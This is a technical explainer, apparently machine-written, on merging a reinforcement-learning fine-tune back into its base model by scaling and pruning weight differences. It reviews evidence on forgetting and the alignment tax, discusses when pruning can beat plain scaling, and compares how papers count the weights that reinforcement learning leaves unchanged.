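# Merging a reinforcement-learning fine-tune back into its base model with pruned weight differences

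## What it means to merge a fine-tuned model back into its base

Merging a fine-tuned language model back into its base is a way to undo part of the fine-tuning. An engineer subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, keeps all or some of the differences, scales them, and adds them to the base weights. The aim is a model that keeps most of the skill it gained and recovers abilities it lost. A typical candidate is a model that reinforcement learning made better at mathematics but worse at, say, following instructions. Merging needs no training data, and the merged model is the same size and takes the same compute to run as either original.

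### Base models and fine-tunes

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the function's adjustable numbers, and a small model has a few billion of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the probabilities improve by some measure. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a raw model that continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a raw model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals.

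Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model by having it imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with the known solution. Training with an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

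In merging, the base model is the model just before the specialised training, whether raw or already instruction-tuned. Much of the literature uses "base" only for raw models, but reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has already had further training. The agents in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), for instance, all start from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Subtracting the raw model's weights from such an agent's weights leaves a difference that combines the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

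Reward alone can pull a model far from where it began, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence here is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives an answer minus the logarithm of the probability the starting model gives it, averaged over answers the current model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and a larger β keeps them closer together. The penalty applies only to outputs on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the weights move or how the model's behavior on unrelated tasks changes. Lambert also notes that many RLVR projects on reasoning now switch the penalty off.

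The two dominant algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO makes each sampled token more or less likely depending on how the outcome compares with the prediction of a second, learned model, and it removes the incentive to push any token's probability beyond a fixed ratio in one update. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the second model's prediction with the average score of a group of answers sampled for the same question. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04.

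### The weight difference and the merging formula

Write b for the base model's weights and f for the fine-tuned model's weights, each a long list of numbers in the same order. The weight difference is

δ = f − b

taken entry by entry. Papers also call it a task vector, or delta parameters. Merging back then follows one formula:

merged weights = b + λ × P(δ)

P is the pruning rule, which sets some entries of δ to zero and keeps the others, sometimes enlarging them. The drop rate is the fraction of entries it sets to zero, and the density is the fraction it keeps. The scaling coefficient is λ. Without pruning, λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values in between give points on the straight line between them.

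A layer with four weights is enough to show how merging works. The numbers below are invented. The layer multiplies each of its four inputs, here 1, 2, 1 and 1, by the corresponding weight and adds up the products.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, b | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned, f | 0.54 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
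| Difference, δ | +0.04 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5, no pruning | 0.52 | −0.205 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Merged, λ = 1, entries 2 and 3 dropped | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| The same drop with rescaling, λ = 1 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| The same drop with rescaling, λ = 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Scaling the weight difference by one half puts every weight, and the output, halfway between the base and the fine-tune. Dropping entries 2 and 3 gives a drop rate of 0.5 but removes only one nonzero entry, because training left the third weight unchanged. Rescaling compensates for the dropped entries by dividing the kept ones by the density, the fraction kept. The density here is 0.5, so rescaling doubles the kept entries, which in this example moves the output past the fine-tuned model's value.

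The merge in the last row has exactly the same weights as the one that dropped the same entries without rescaling. Each kept entry is multiplied by λ divided by the density, so the choice of λ can cancel the rescaling. Two merges with the same λ may therefore change the base by very different amounts, and a fair test of a pruning rule has to compare it with an unpruned merge at several values of λ.

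### Where the idea came from

Halfway weights gave a halfway output in the table because a single layer is linear in its weights, but a whole network is not. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging works much better between a model and its own fine-tune. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to captions. Other researchers had trained only CLIP's final layer on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2 to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on five altered versions of the benchmark, with sketches or unusual scenes, fell from 73.3 to 71.8 percent.

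Wortsman and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights as (1 − α) × base + α × fine-tuned. This equals b + α × δ, the merging formula without pruning and with α in place of λ. They recommended α = 0.5 when no better value is known. On six further shifts in the data, such as satellite images from new places, this equal mix beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the data the model had trained on.

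*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest earlier work on merging back to preserve general abilities. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on nine tasks it did poorly and interpolated the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original. They chose the mixture using held-out data from both the new task and a task the model already did well. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed within one point of the original. The trade-off was smaller for larger models. These results support the general approach, but they come from supervised training on images and so provide little evidence about the weight changes that reinforcement learning makes.

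*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) called the difference δ a task vector and treated it as something to add, subtract and combine, with λ chosen on held-out data. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little loss of fluency. Adding the task vectors of two image tasks to one base kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight kept 91.2 percent.

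The standard explanation for why any of this works is that fine-tuning moves a model only a short way. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe models with a shared starting point as lying in the same basin of the loss, the error measure that training reduces, so that a straight line between them crosses no ridge. They give a bound for the midpoint:

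loss at the midpoint ≤ average loss of the two ends + (L/8) × (distance between them)²

L measures how sharply the loss can curve. The bound is stated for two fine-tunes of one base, but it requires only a smooth loss, so one of the two models can be the base itself. The distance between them is then the length of δ. If δ is short enough, a half-strength merge keeps at least about half of the improvement on the target task and recovers at least about half of the performance lost on other tasks, both measured by loss. Nobody knows L for a large network, and benchmark scores need not follow the loss, so the bound explains why merging back is plausible but does not predict any result.

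*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) merged fine-tuned robot controllers into their pretrained versions, and repeated the step for each new skill with the last merged model as the base. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) mixed early and late checkpoints of supervised fine-tunes. Reinforcement learning starting from the mixture reached higher first-attempt accuracy, with less data, than reinforcement learning starting from either checkpoint.

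A closer case is *AgentCPM-Explore* (AgentCPM Team, 2026). The team found that supervised fine-tuning on web-research tasks damaged a four-billion-weight model's handling of long texts and complex instructions, and merged the fine-tune with its base before starting reinforcement learning. They used DELLA, one of the pruning rules, with λ = 0.9 and a density of 1.0. At that density nothing is dropped, so the merge only scaled the weight differences. The main results table has no row for the unmerged fine-tune, so it does not isolate the merge's effect. In both language-model cases, the merge came before reinforcement learning and used weights from supervised training.

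Merging back is an alternative to precautions taken during training. A stronger drift penalty (a larger β) keeps the model's answers closer to those of the starting model. Replay mixes general data into the specialised training. Lambert recounts that OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an added term for predicting pretraining text, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. Training fewer weights, in the extreme only the final layer, leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

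Each of these needs a new training run for every setting an engineer wants to try, whereas the engineer can change λ in minutes after training. In patching experiments on CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues found that interpolation alone gave the same trade-offs between old and new tasks as stopping training early, penalizing movement away from the starting weights, or using different training settings.

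### One model or several

Most work on merging aims instead to combine several models into one. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem this way, and its formula for task arithmetic adds up the differences of all the specialists: base + λ × (δ₁ + δ₂ + …). Adding differences creates a problem that a single fine-tune does not have. Suppose training on mathematics raised a certain weight by 0.04 and training on code lowered it by 0.06. The average change is −0.01, which helps neither skill. If the code training had instead raised the weight by a meaningless 0.002, the average would be 0.021, and the useful change from mathematics would have shrunk by almost half.

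*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two main sources of interference between models: opposing signs, and redundant values that dilute important ones. Sign conflicts occurred even between two models and became more common as the number of models grew to eleven. The method keeps only the largest entries in each model's weight difference, chooses one sign for each weight by comparing the total positive and negative movement across models, and then averages the entries with that sign.

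With a single model, only the trimming and the multiplication by λ in that procedure have any effect. The elected sign is the sign each entry already has, and averaging a single value leaves it unchanged.

Other pruning rules have a similar rationale. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), the paper that proposed DARE, hypothesizes that random dropping reduces interference when several models are merged. In *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems*, Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2025) group DARE, DELLA, TIES-Merging and Breadcrumbs together as methods for suppressing interference before a merge. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), most merging methods were also developed on the assumption that the updates come from supervised fine-tuning. In that paper's test, every method tried lowered performance when used to combine two models trained by reinforcement learning. Because the test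 merged two specialists, it is not direct evidence against merging one of them back into its base.

Two of the usual reasons for pruning, resolving sign conflicts between fine-tunes and preventing one fine-tune's changes from being diluted by another's, do not apply when there is only one fine-tune. Scaling by λ shrinks every change by the same factor. Pruning can do better only if the changes that damaged general abilities are at least partly in different entries of δ from the changes that produced the target gain, and if the pruning rule can distinguish them by size or some other observable property. If both kinds of change are spread over the same entries, pruning is a rougher way of shrinking δ.

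Yadav and colleagues took eleven task-specific models and, for each one separately, kept the largest 20 percent of the changes from fine-tuning and reset the other weights to their starting values. This is the same as merging back with pruning and λ = 1. Average performance on the models' own tasks was about the same as with every change kept, so pruning can preserve the gain on the target task, at least in supervised fine-tunes. They did not measure whether the discarded 80 percent had caused any of the damage to other abilities.

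## General ability lost in reinforcement learning, and scaling down the difference to recover it

Merging back can help only if the specialised training weakened some of the model's abilities. The evidence that reinforcement learning does this is mixed. Some careful experiments found almost no loss, while others found that particular abilities declined even though most scores rose.

### How much reinforcement learning forgets

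In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of one for success and zero for failure and no drift penalty, and others with SFT on the same questions. For mathematics, the SFT example answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (broad knowledge), IFEval (instruction following) and HumanEval (programming).

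How much a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain in new-task accuracy came with a sharp drop in the old scores. The contrast was the same when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can and was tested on its old skill of opening and closing drawers.

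They propose that this happens because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. It strengthens answers that the model already gives with some probability, so among the many ways of solving a task it tends to settle on one close to the starting model. SFT pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere, however unlikely the model was to give them. A further experiment on the chemistry task supports this, because the trade-off depended on where the answers came from and not on whether the model also learned from wrong ones. A simple method that samples the model's answers and trains only on the correct ones made much the same trade-off as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

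Forgetting also tracked the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task's questions (here averaged over the base model's answers). The researchers first tested this in a toy setting, training a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measuring how much worse it became at classifying clothes. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the figure was 71 percent. In the toy setting, the researchers could also work out which labels solve the task with the least possible divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

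The size of the weight change was a much poorer guide. In the toy setting, the sum of the absolute changes explained 34 percent of the variation, while a distance that weighted each parameter by its influence on the old task explained 58 percent. Scaling and pruning both act on weights, so this is some reason to doubt that the harmful changes can be found by their size. The evidence is indirect, because the figures compare whole models and don't show which entries within a model do the damage.

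Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found clearer losses in models that take images as well as text. They compared public reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on six tests that call for perception more than reasoning, such as reading text in pictures. The reasoning models generally scored lower. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had rewarded many abilities at once, scored close to the model it started from. Because public models often go through complicated training pipelines, this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

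Their own run does. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by RLVR on visual reasoning questions alone, with the drift penalty switched off. Five of the nine benchmarks they report are these:

| Benchmark | Base | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (outlining the object a sentence describes) | 65.13 | 57.58 | −7.55 |
| OCRBenchv2 (reading text in images) | 39.49 | 38.55 | −0.94 |
| MMBench (general questions about images) | 71.82 | 77.84 | +6.02 |
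| VizWiz (questions from blind people about their photos) | 50.82 | 62.45 | +11.63 |
| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 9.54 | 24.87 | +15.33 |

The other four scores also rose. Phan and colleagues call the result significant forgetting, which is fair for LISA but not for the run as a whole. A merge would affect all nine scores. If each changed linearly with λ, which is only a rough approximation, a half-strength merge would regain 3.8 points on LISA but lose 5.8 on VizWiz and 7.7 on MathVision.

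Some of these changes may have more to do with the format of the answers than with ability. Vision-R1-7B, one of the public reasoning models, scored zero on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, while the Qwen base scored 67.62. It is more likely that the scoring program could not parse the model's answers than that the model lost all its knowledge. Conversely, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.20 on the multiple-choice test ScienceQA before training and above 64 in every version that Phan and colleagues trained.

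They also had their own remedy, which mixes perception data into the reinforcement learning and shifts emphasis towards the rewards that are still unstable. The resulting model beat the base model on all nine benchmarks, scoring 67.24 on LISA, and beat the reasoning-only model on eight. They did not compare this remedy with merging, which would have to match it.

An engineer therefore has to measure the loss before trying to repair it. An average over many benchmarks can hide a loss in one ability. If no ability was lost, a smaller λ only removes part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

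### Why part of the difference can be enough

The simplest remedy, plain scaling, keeps every entry of the weight difference and sets λ below 1. Because losses are usually curved, halving the difference can give a better trade-off than halving both the gain and the damage.

General training has already brought the base model close to a low point of the loss on general tasks, where the slope is almost flat, so the first steps away from it raise that loss only slightly. The last steps towards the fine-tuned model also bring little improvement on the target task, because that model is close to a low point of the target task's loss. A model somewhere in between keeps the steps that most improve the target task and leaves out those that most harm general ability.

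Two invented quadratic losses make this concrete. Suppose that on the straight line from the base (λ = 0) to the fine-tune (λ = 1)

target loss = 1.0 + 0.8 × (1 − λ)²

general loss = 2.0 + 0.2 × λ²

Fine-tuning then lowers the target loss from 1.8 to 1.0 and raises the general loss from 2.0 to 2.2.

| λ | Target loss | General loss | Gain kept | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.800 | 2.000 | 0% | 100% |
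| 0.2 | 1.512 | 2.008 | 36% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.200 | 2.050 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.032 | 2.128 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.008 | 2.162 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.200 | 100% | 0% |

The half-strength merge keeps three quarters of the gain and removes three quarters of the damage. These fractions do not depend on the factors 0.8 and 0.2, because a merge at strength λ always keeps 1 − (1 − λ)² of the gain and removes 1 − λ² of the damage. The argument also works for any loss that curves upwards everywhere between the two models, because such a loss lies on or below the straight line joining its end values. The merge then keeps at least a fraction λ of the gain and suffers at most a fraction λ of the damage.

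The KL divergence gives a second reason to think that scaling down the weight difference may recover general ability. For small changes in the weights, the divergence from the base model grows with the square of the scaling factor λ, so a half-strength merge has about a quarter of the divergence of the full fine-tune. If forgetting follows divergence in merged models, as it did in the trained models of Shenfeld and colleagues, most of the forgetting should disappear early as λ falls. They did not test merged models, so this is a prediction.

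The argument fails when the two models are too far apart for the loss to stay low along the line between them. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to turn Gemma3-1B, an instruction-tuned model, into a product recommender that predicts the code of the next item a shopper will choose. Scores on eight text benchmarks fell to about the level of guessing, and nearly all of the drop came within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps. When they interpolated between the finished recommender and the original model, no value of λ produced a model that both recommended well and handled text well.

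They attribute this to too much forgetting before the merge. In another run, they averaged the model with the original at regular intervals during training, and text scores were lower at checkpoints where more weights had changed sign. Their own method therefore averages the two models during training whenever the distance between them passes a limit. Recommending products by code is an extreme case because the supervised targets use a vocabulary the original model had never seen. A reinforcement-learning run that leaves the model's answers close to their starting distribution is less likely to move the model so far from the original, though a long run without a drift penalty might.

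Even when a merged model's loss is low, it can keep a smaller share of the gain in benchmark scores than of the improvement in loss. Suppose a mathematics problem needs twenty correct steps in a row, and training raised the chance of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.98. The chance of solving the problem rises from 12 to 67 percent. A merge that keeps three quarters of the improvement per step, as in the table, gets each step right with probability 0.96 and solves 44 percent of the problems, which keeps only 59 percent of the gain in solved problems. These numbers are again invented, but RLVR usually trains long chains of reasoning, where a modest loss of reliability at each step can greatly reduce the share of problems solved.

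### Averaging away the alignment tax

The first tests of plain scaling on language models after reinforcement learning used models trained on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the ability a model loses in this training the alignment tax.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained it on conversations by SFT to produce the base model for the merge. They then applied rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These losses occurred even though the model was training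 on its own answers, so on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting.

They then tried several remedies, each at several strengths, including averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights (LoRA), and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method.

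Averaging also beat replay of pretraining data on two of three groups of benchmarks, even when replay used up to four times as much data as RLHF. Replay succeeded in the vision experiments of Phan and colleagues, but they chose data close to the abilities they wanted to protect, such as locating objects in pictures. Lin and colleagues instead sampled about 0.01 percent of a huge general collection. Replay works well when an engineer knows which ability is at risk, but averaging doesn't require that knowledge.

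Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the weight difference, and report that it consistently reduced the tax without hurting alignment. In the quadratic example, the same setting would lose almost two thirds of the gain. Either the reward in their runs levelled off at a small λ, or the quadratic is a poor model of preference scores.

They also found that averaging only the first eight of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers, while leaving the rest as RLHF had made them, improved both the reward and the language benchmarks. This led them to a variant with a separate λ for each third of the network, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the average of the three fixed. They tested it with an average λ of 0.2 on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The model's win rate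 against GPT-4, with GPT-4 also as the judge, rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, and its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. On a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose only from 11.3 to 11.5 percent.

A merged model that beats both of its parents needs an explanation beyond the curved losses above. Lin and colleagues offer one based on features, the properties of the input that a model relies on. In their simplified theory, two one-layer classifiers each use n features, of which they share m, and each feature fails with probability p. When the two tasks are similar, averaging improves accuracy more than when they are unrelated, and the extra benefit is

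F(√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + m)) − F((1 − p) × √n)

where F is a cumulative distribution function, which rises with its argument. If the models share no features (m = 0), the first term equals that of a single model with 2n features, which is less likely to fail. If they share all of them (m = n), the two terms are equal and the extra benefit is zero. The authors argue that the lowest layers do similar work for every task, which would explain the result for the first eight layers. A fine-tune, however, starts with all the features of its base. The overlap is probably large when a model merges back into its own base, and the benefit correspondingly small.

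In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared plain averaging with DARE and TIES-Merging, two methods that prune. They trained three instruction-tuned models by DPO on a fixed set of about 61,000 preference pairs. The models did not learn from their own answers, so the results are not direct evidence about RLVR. After training, they merged each DPO model with the instruction-tuned model it started from by combining the two models' weight differences from the raw pretrained model.

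For the linear merge this roundabout route leads back to plain scaling. Write r for the raw model's weights, s for the instruction-tuned model's and d for the DPO model's. If the two merging weights are w and 1 − w, then

r + w × (d − r) + (1 − w) × (s − r) = s + w × (d − s)

which is the merging formula with s as the base and w as λ. With DARE and TIES-Merging the equality breaks down, because these methods also drop some of the changes that instruction tuning had made. Neither is strictly a test of merging one pruned difference back into its base.

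The table gives each model's scores relative to the unmerged DPO model. The average covers seven groups of benchmarks. GPT-4 models grade the two preference tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

| Model | Version | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Before DPO | 0.0 | −0.22 | −0.80 |
| | Linear | +0.2 | −0.03 | −0.96 |
| | DARE | +0.2 | +0.09 | −0.72 |
| | TIES-Merging | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.41 |
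| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | −1.1 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| | Linear | −0.2 | −0.28 | −1.65 |
| | DARE | +0.2 | −0.13 | −1.59 |
| | TIES-Merging | +0.6 | −0.21 | −1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | −0.3 | −0.07 | −1.18 |
| | Linear | −1.2 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| | DARE | +0.5 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| | TIES-Merging | 0.0 | +0.01 | +0.21 |

The rows for the models before DPO show that none of the three had a higher benchmark average than it did after DPO, so on average there was no lost ability to recover. Some individual abilities did get worse. For instance, the 7B model mixed words from another language into its answers more often after DPO. But the experiment as a whole is a weak test of recovery.

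The results slightly favour DARE, which equalled the linear merge on the smallest model's average and beat it by 0.4 and 1.7 points on the others. Three quarters of the largest gap, on Llama-3-8B, comes from a single test that checks 244 answers for stray words in the wrong language. On that test the linear merge scored 36.9 and DARE 45.9, while the models before and after DPO both scored about 41.5. Lu and colleagues also tried at least three densities and five weights for each method and kept the best setting. A linear merge has no density to vary, so the pruning methods probably had more chances of a lucky result. DARE's leads over the linear merge are mostly small on the preference tests, where the judge's scores vary from run to run by about 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.5 on AlpacaEval.

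Lu and colleagues concluded that a single merge after training can only trade one ability against another, and moved the merging into training. At every step, their optimizer randomly drops part of the update and adds a tiny share of the weight difference from instruction tuning. The DARE version raised the benchmark average by 0.5 to 1.3 points over ordinary DPO and improved both preference scores on all three models. On the smallest model, MT-Bench scores fell towards those of ordinary training as merges became less frequent. The method can evidently achieve more than a single merge after training, but it loses the main convenience of merging back, which is that it can be done once training is over.

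### Two released models that relied on scaling

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a merge used in a released model with three billion weights. After SFT, the developers trained the model on preference pairs with a variant of DPO. Scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following improved, but performance fell on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. The developers traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage of training on reasoning texts, and partly to the preference data, which was cut off at 24,000 tokens.

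They first averaged several checkpoints from the preference training. Then they merged that average, weighted 0.9, with a checkpoint from the middle of training that was strong on long inputs, weighted 0.1. If that checkpoint is treated as the base, this is plain scaling with λ = 0.9. The base comes from earlier in training than usual, so the weight difference includes the effects of SFT as well as preference training.

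The merged model regained the pretrained model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In the quadratic example, λ = 0.9 removes only 19 percent of the damage, so the merged model recovered far more than the example would suggest. Long-context ability may depend on a small shift that mixing in the older weights at 10 percent is enough to reverse. Averaging the checkpoints may also have contributed, since Hugging Face reports the combined result of averaging and merging.

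*AgentCPM-Explore* used merging for a different purpose, to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The team had trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 for four epochs on records of a stronger model doing web research, and believed that losing general abilities in this training had also made the model worse at research. They intended the merge with the base model to give reinforcement learning a better starting point and more room to explore.

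At the density of 1.0 that they chose, DELLA drops nothing and has nothing to rescale. Its remaining step, a comparison of signs like the one in TIES-Merging, had no effect either. The base differs from itself by zero in every entry, which leaves only the fine-tune's difference to take part in the average. The merged weights were therefore

base + 0.9 × (fine-tune − base)

This is plain scaling under the name of a pruning method, and no evidence for DELLA's way of choosing entries.

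It is also only weak evidence for scaling. The merged model scored 60.1 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with tools, and 35.9 on SEAL-0, a test of answering from search results. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 63.9 and 40.5. It also raised the other six scores in the main table, one of them by only 0.1. The table has no row for the unmerged fine-tune, but even that row would not show how much general ability the merge restored, because all eight benchmarks test research agents. The team also did not report a run of reinforcement learning without the merge.

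### The standard for a pruning rule

Plain scaling has one setting and involves no choice of entries, and curved losses alone can make it work well. Pruning gets less help from the curves. To see why, split the quadratic example over two weights that contribute equally to everything. Let u and v be the fractions of the two weight changes that the merge keeps:

target loss = 1.0 + 0.4 × (1 − u)² + 0.4 × (1 − v)²

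general loss = 2.0 + 0.1 × u² + 0.1 × v²

Scaling both changes by one half again keeps 75 percent of the gain and removes 75 percent of the damage. Keeping the first change whole and dropping the second, without rescaling, gives a target loss of 1.4 and a general loss of 2.1, so it keeps only 50 percent of the gain and removes only 50 percent of the damage. Both merges change the weights by the same total amount, but the early part of each change gives more gain for the damage it does than the later part. The pruned merge makes all of one change, including the less favorable later part, and misses the early part of the other.

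The outcome is different if the first weight produces the whole gain and the second does all the damage. Scaling by one half still gives 75 percent of both the gain and the damage. Dropping the second change keeps all of the gain and removes all of the damage, while dropping the first loses the gain and leaves the damage. A rule that picks one of the two at random gets 50 percent of each on average, which is again worse than scaling. So pruning has to find the harmful entries more often than chance to make up for its disadvantage against scaling.

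A pruning rule is therefore worth using only if, at the same target gain, the pruned merge keeps more general ability than the best merge that scales the difference without dropping any of it. Beating the unmerged fine-tune is not enough. If the AgentCPM team had set the density to 0.7 and general ability had returned, a comparison with the fine-tune alone would not have shown whether scaling by λ = 0.9 could have produced the same improvement without pruning.

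## What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

How much a pruning rule removes depends on how many entries of the weight difference are already zero. Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged, so most entries are zero, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight. Researchers disagree about the reason, and their counts of changed weights vary partly because they define a change differently.

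### Counting unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the fraction of weights that training left unchanged:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of nonzero entries of δ) / (number of weights)

The number of weights that change depends on the precision of the format used to store them. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading 1. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between values is wider for larger numbers. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01 and about 0.0005 near 0.1. Rounding to bfloat16 usually erases a change smaller than half the gap.

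Many papers also use a tolerance, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less. The five weights below are invented, and each starts at the bfloat16 number closest to the value shown.

| Base weight | Gap to the next 16-bit number | Change in training | Change after rounding | Above the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00002 | 0 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.00002 | 0 | No |
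| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.00004 | 0.000061 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.000006 | 0.0000076 | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000006 | 0.0000062 | No |

Training changed all five weights, so the update sparsity before rounding is zero. It rises to 40 percent after rounding and 80 percent with the tolerance. The last weight counts as unchanged even though it grew by 6 percent.

The tolerance can hide changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002, because even the smallest possible change to a larger weight exceeds it. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, used the usual tolerance for their main results but also recounted with smaller ones. With the smaller tolerances, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0 to 71.8 percent for Eurus-7b-kto and from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for a mathematics model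 trained with PPO, but it barely moved for DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model, from 68.5 to 68.1 percent.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most a thousandth of the larger one. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least about 0.4 percent, so this test detects every stored change. It can find far fewer unchanged weights than the fixed tolerance used in *Sparsity Curse*. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, *The Path Not Taken* reports 53.8 percent of weights unchanged and *Sparsity Curse* reports 77.4 percent. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the figures are 45.5 and 70.3 percent, respectively. The count that includes every stored change is the relevant one for merging, because the merging formula adds every nonzero difference to the base, however small.

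### How much changes, and where

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models from before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged across ten models and seven algorithms, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model for about 8,000 steps, had 86 percent of its weights unchanged.

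The paper's summary is that reinforcement learning updates 5 to 30 percent of the weights. This needs some care, because four of the seven algorithms, including DPO, learn from fixed preference data rather than from answers the model writes during training. In the four models trained on their own answers, 14.0 to 31.5 percent of the weights changed. An appendix also lists a preference-trained model, mistral-orpo-alpha, in which 47 percent changed.

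Later counts widened the range. In *Sparsity Curse*, the ranges for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap. One supervised fine-tune of a small reasoning model left 60.4 percent of the weights unchanged, while one of the reinforcement-learning models left only 46.5 percent unchanged. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* compares three agents that different teams trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. The coding agent changed 3.2 percent of the weights, the tool-use agent 46.2 percent, and the long-context memory agent 54.3 percent, so the starting model does not determine the sparsity. The task may matter, but so may the learning rate and the length of training.

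| Source | Rule for "unchanged" | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Moved by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| *Sparsity Curse* | Moved by at most 0.00001 | 46.5–85.7% | 2.3–60.4% |
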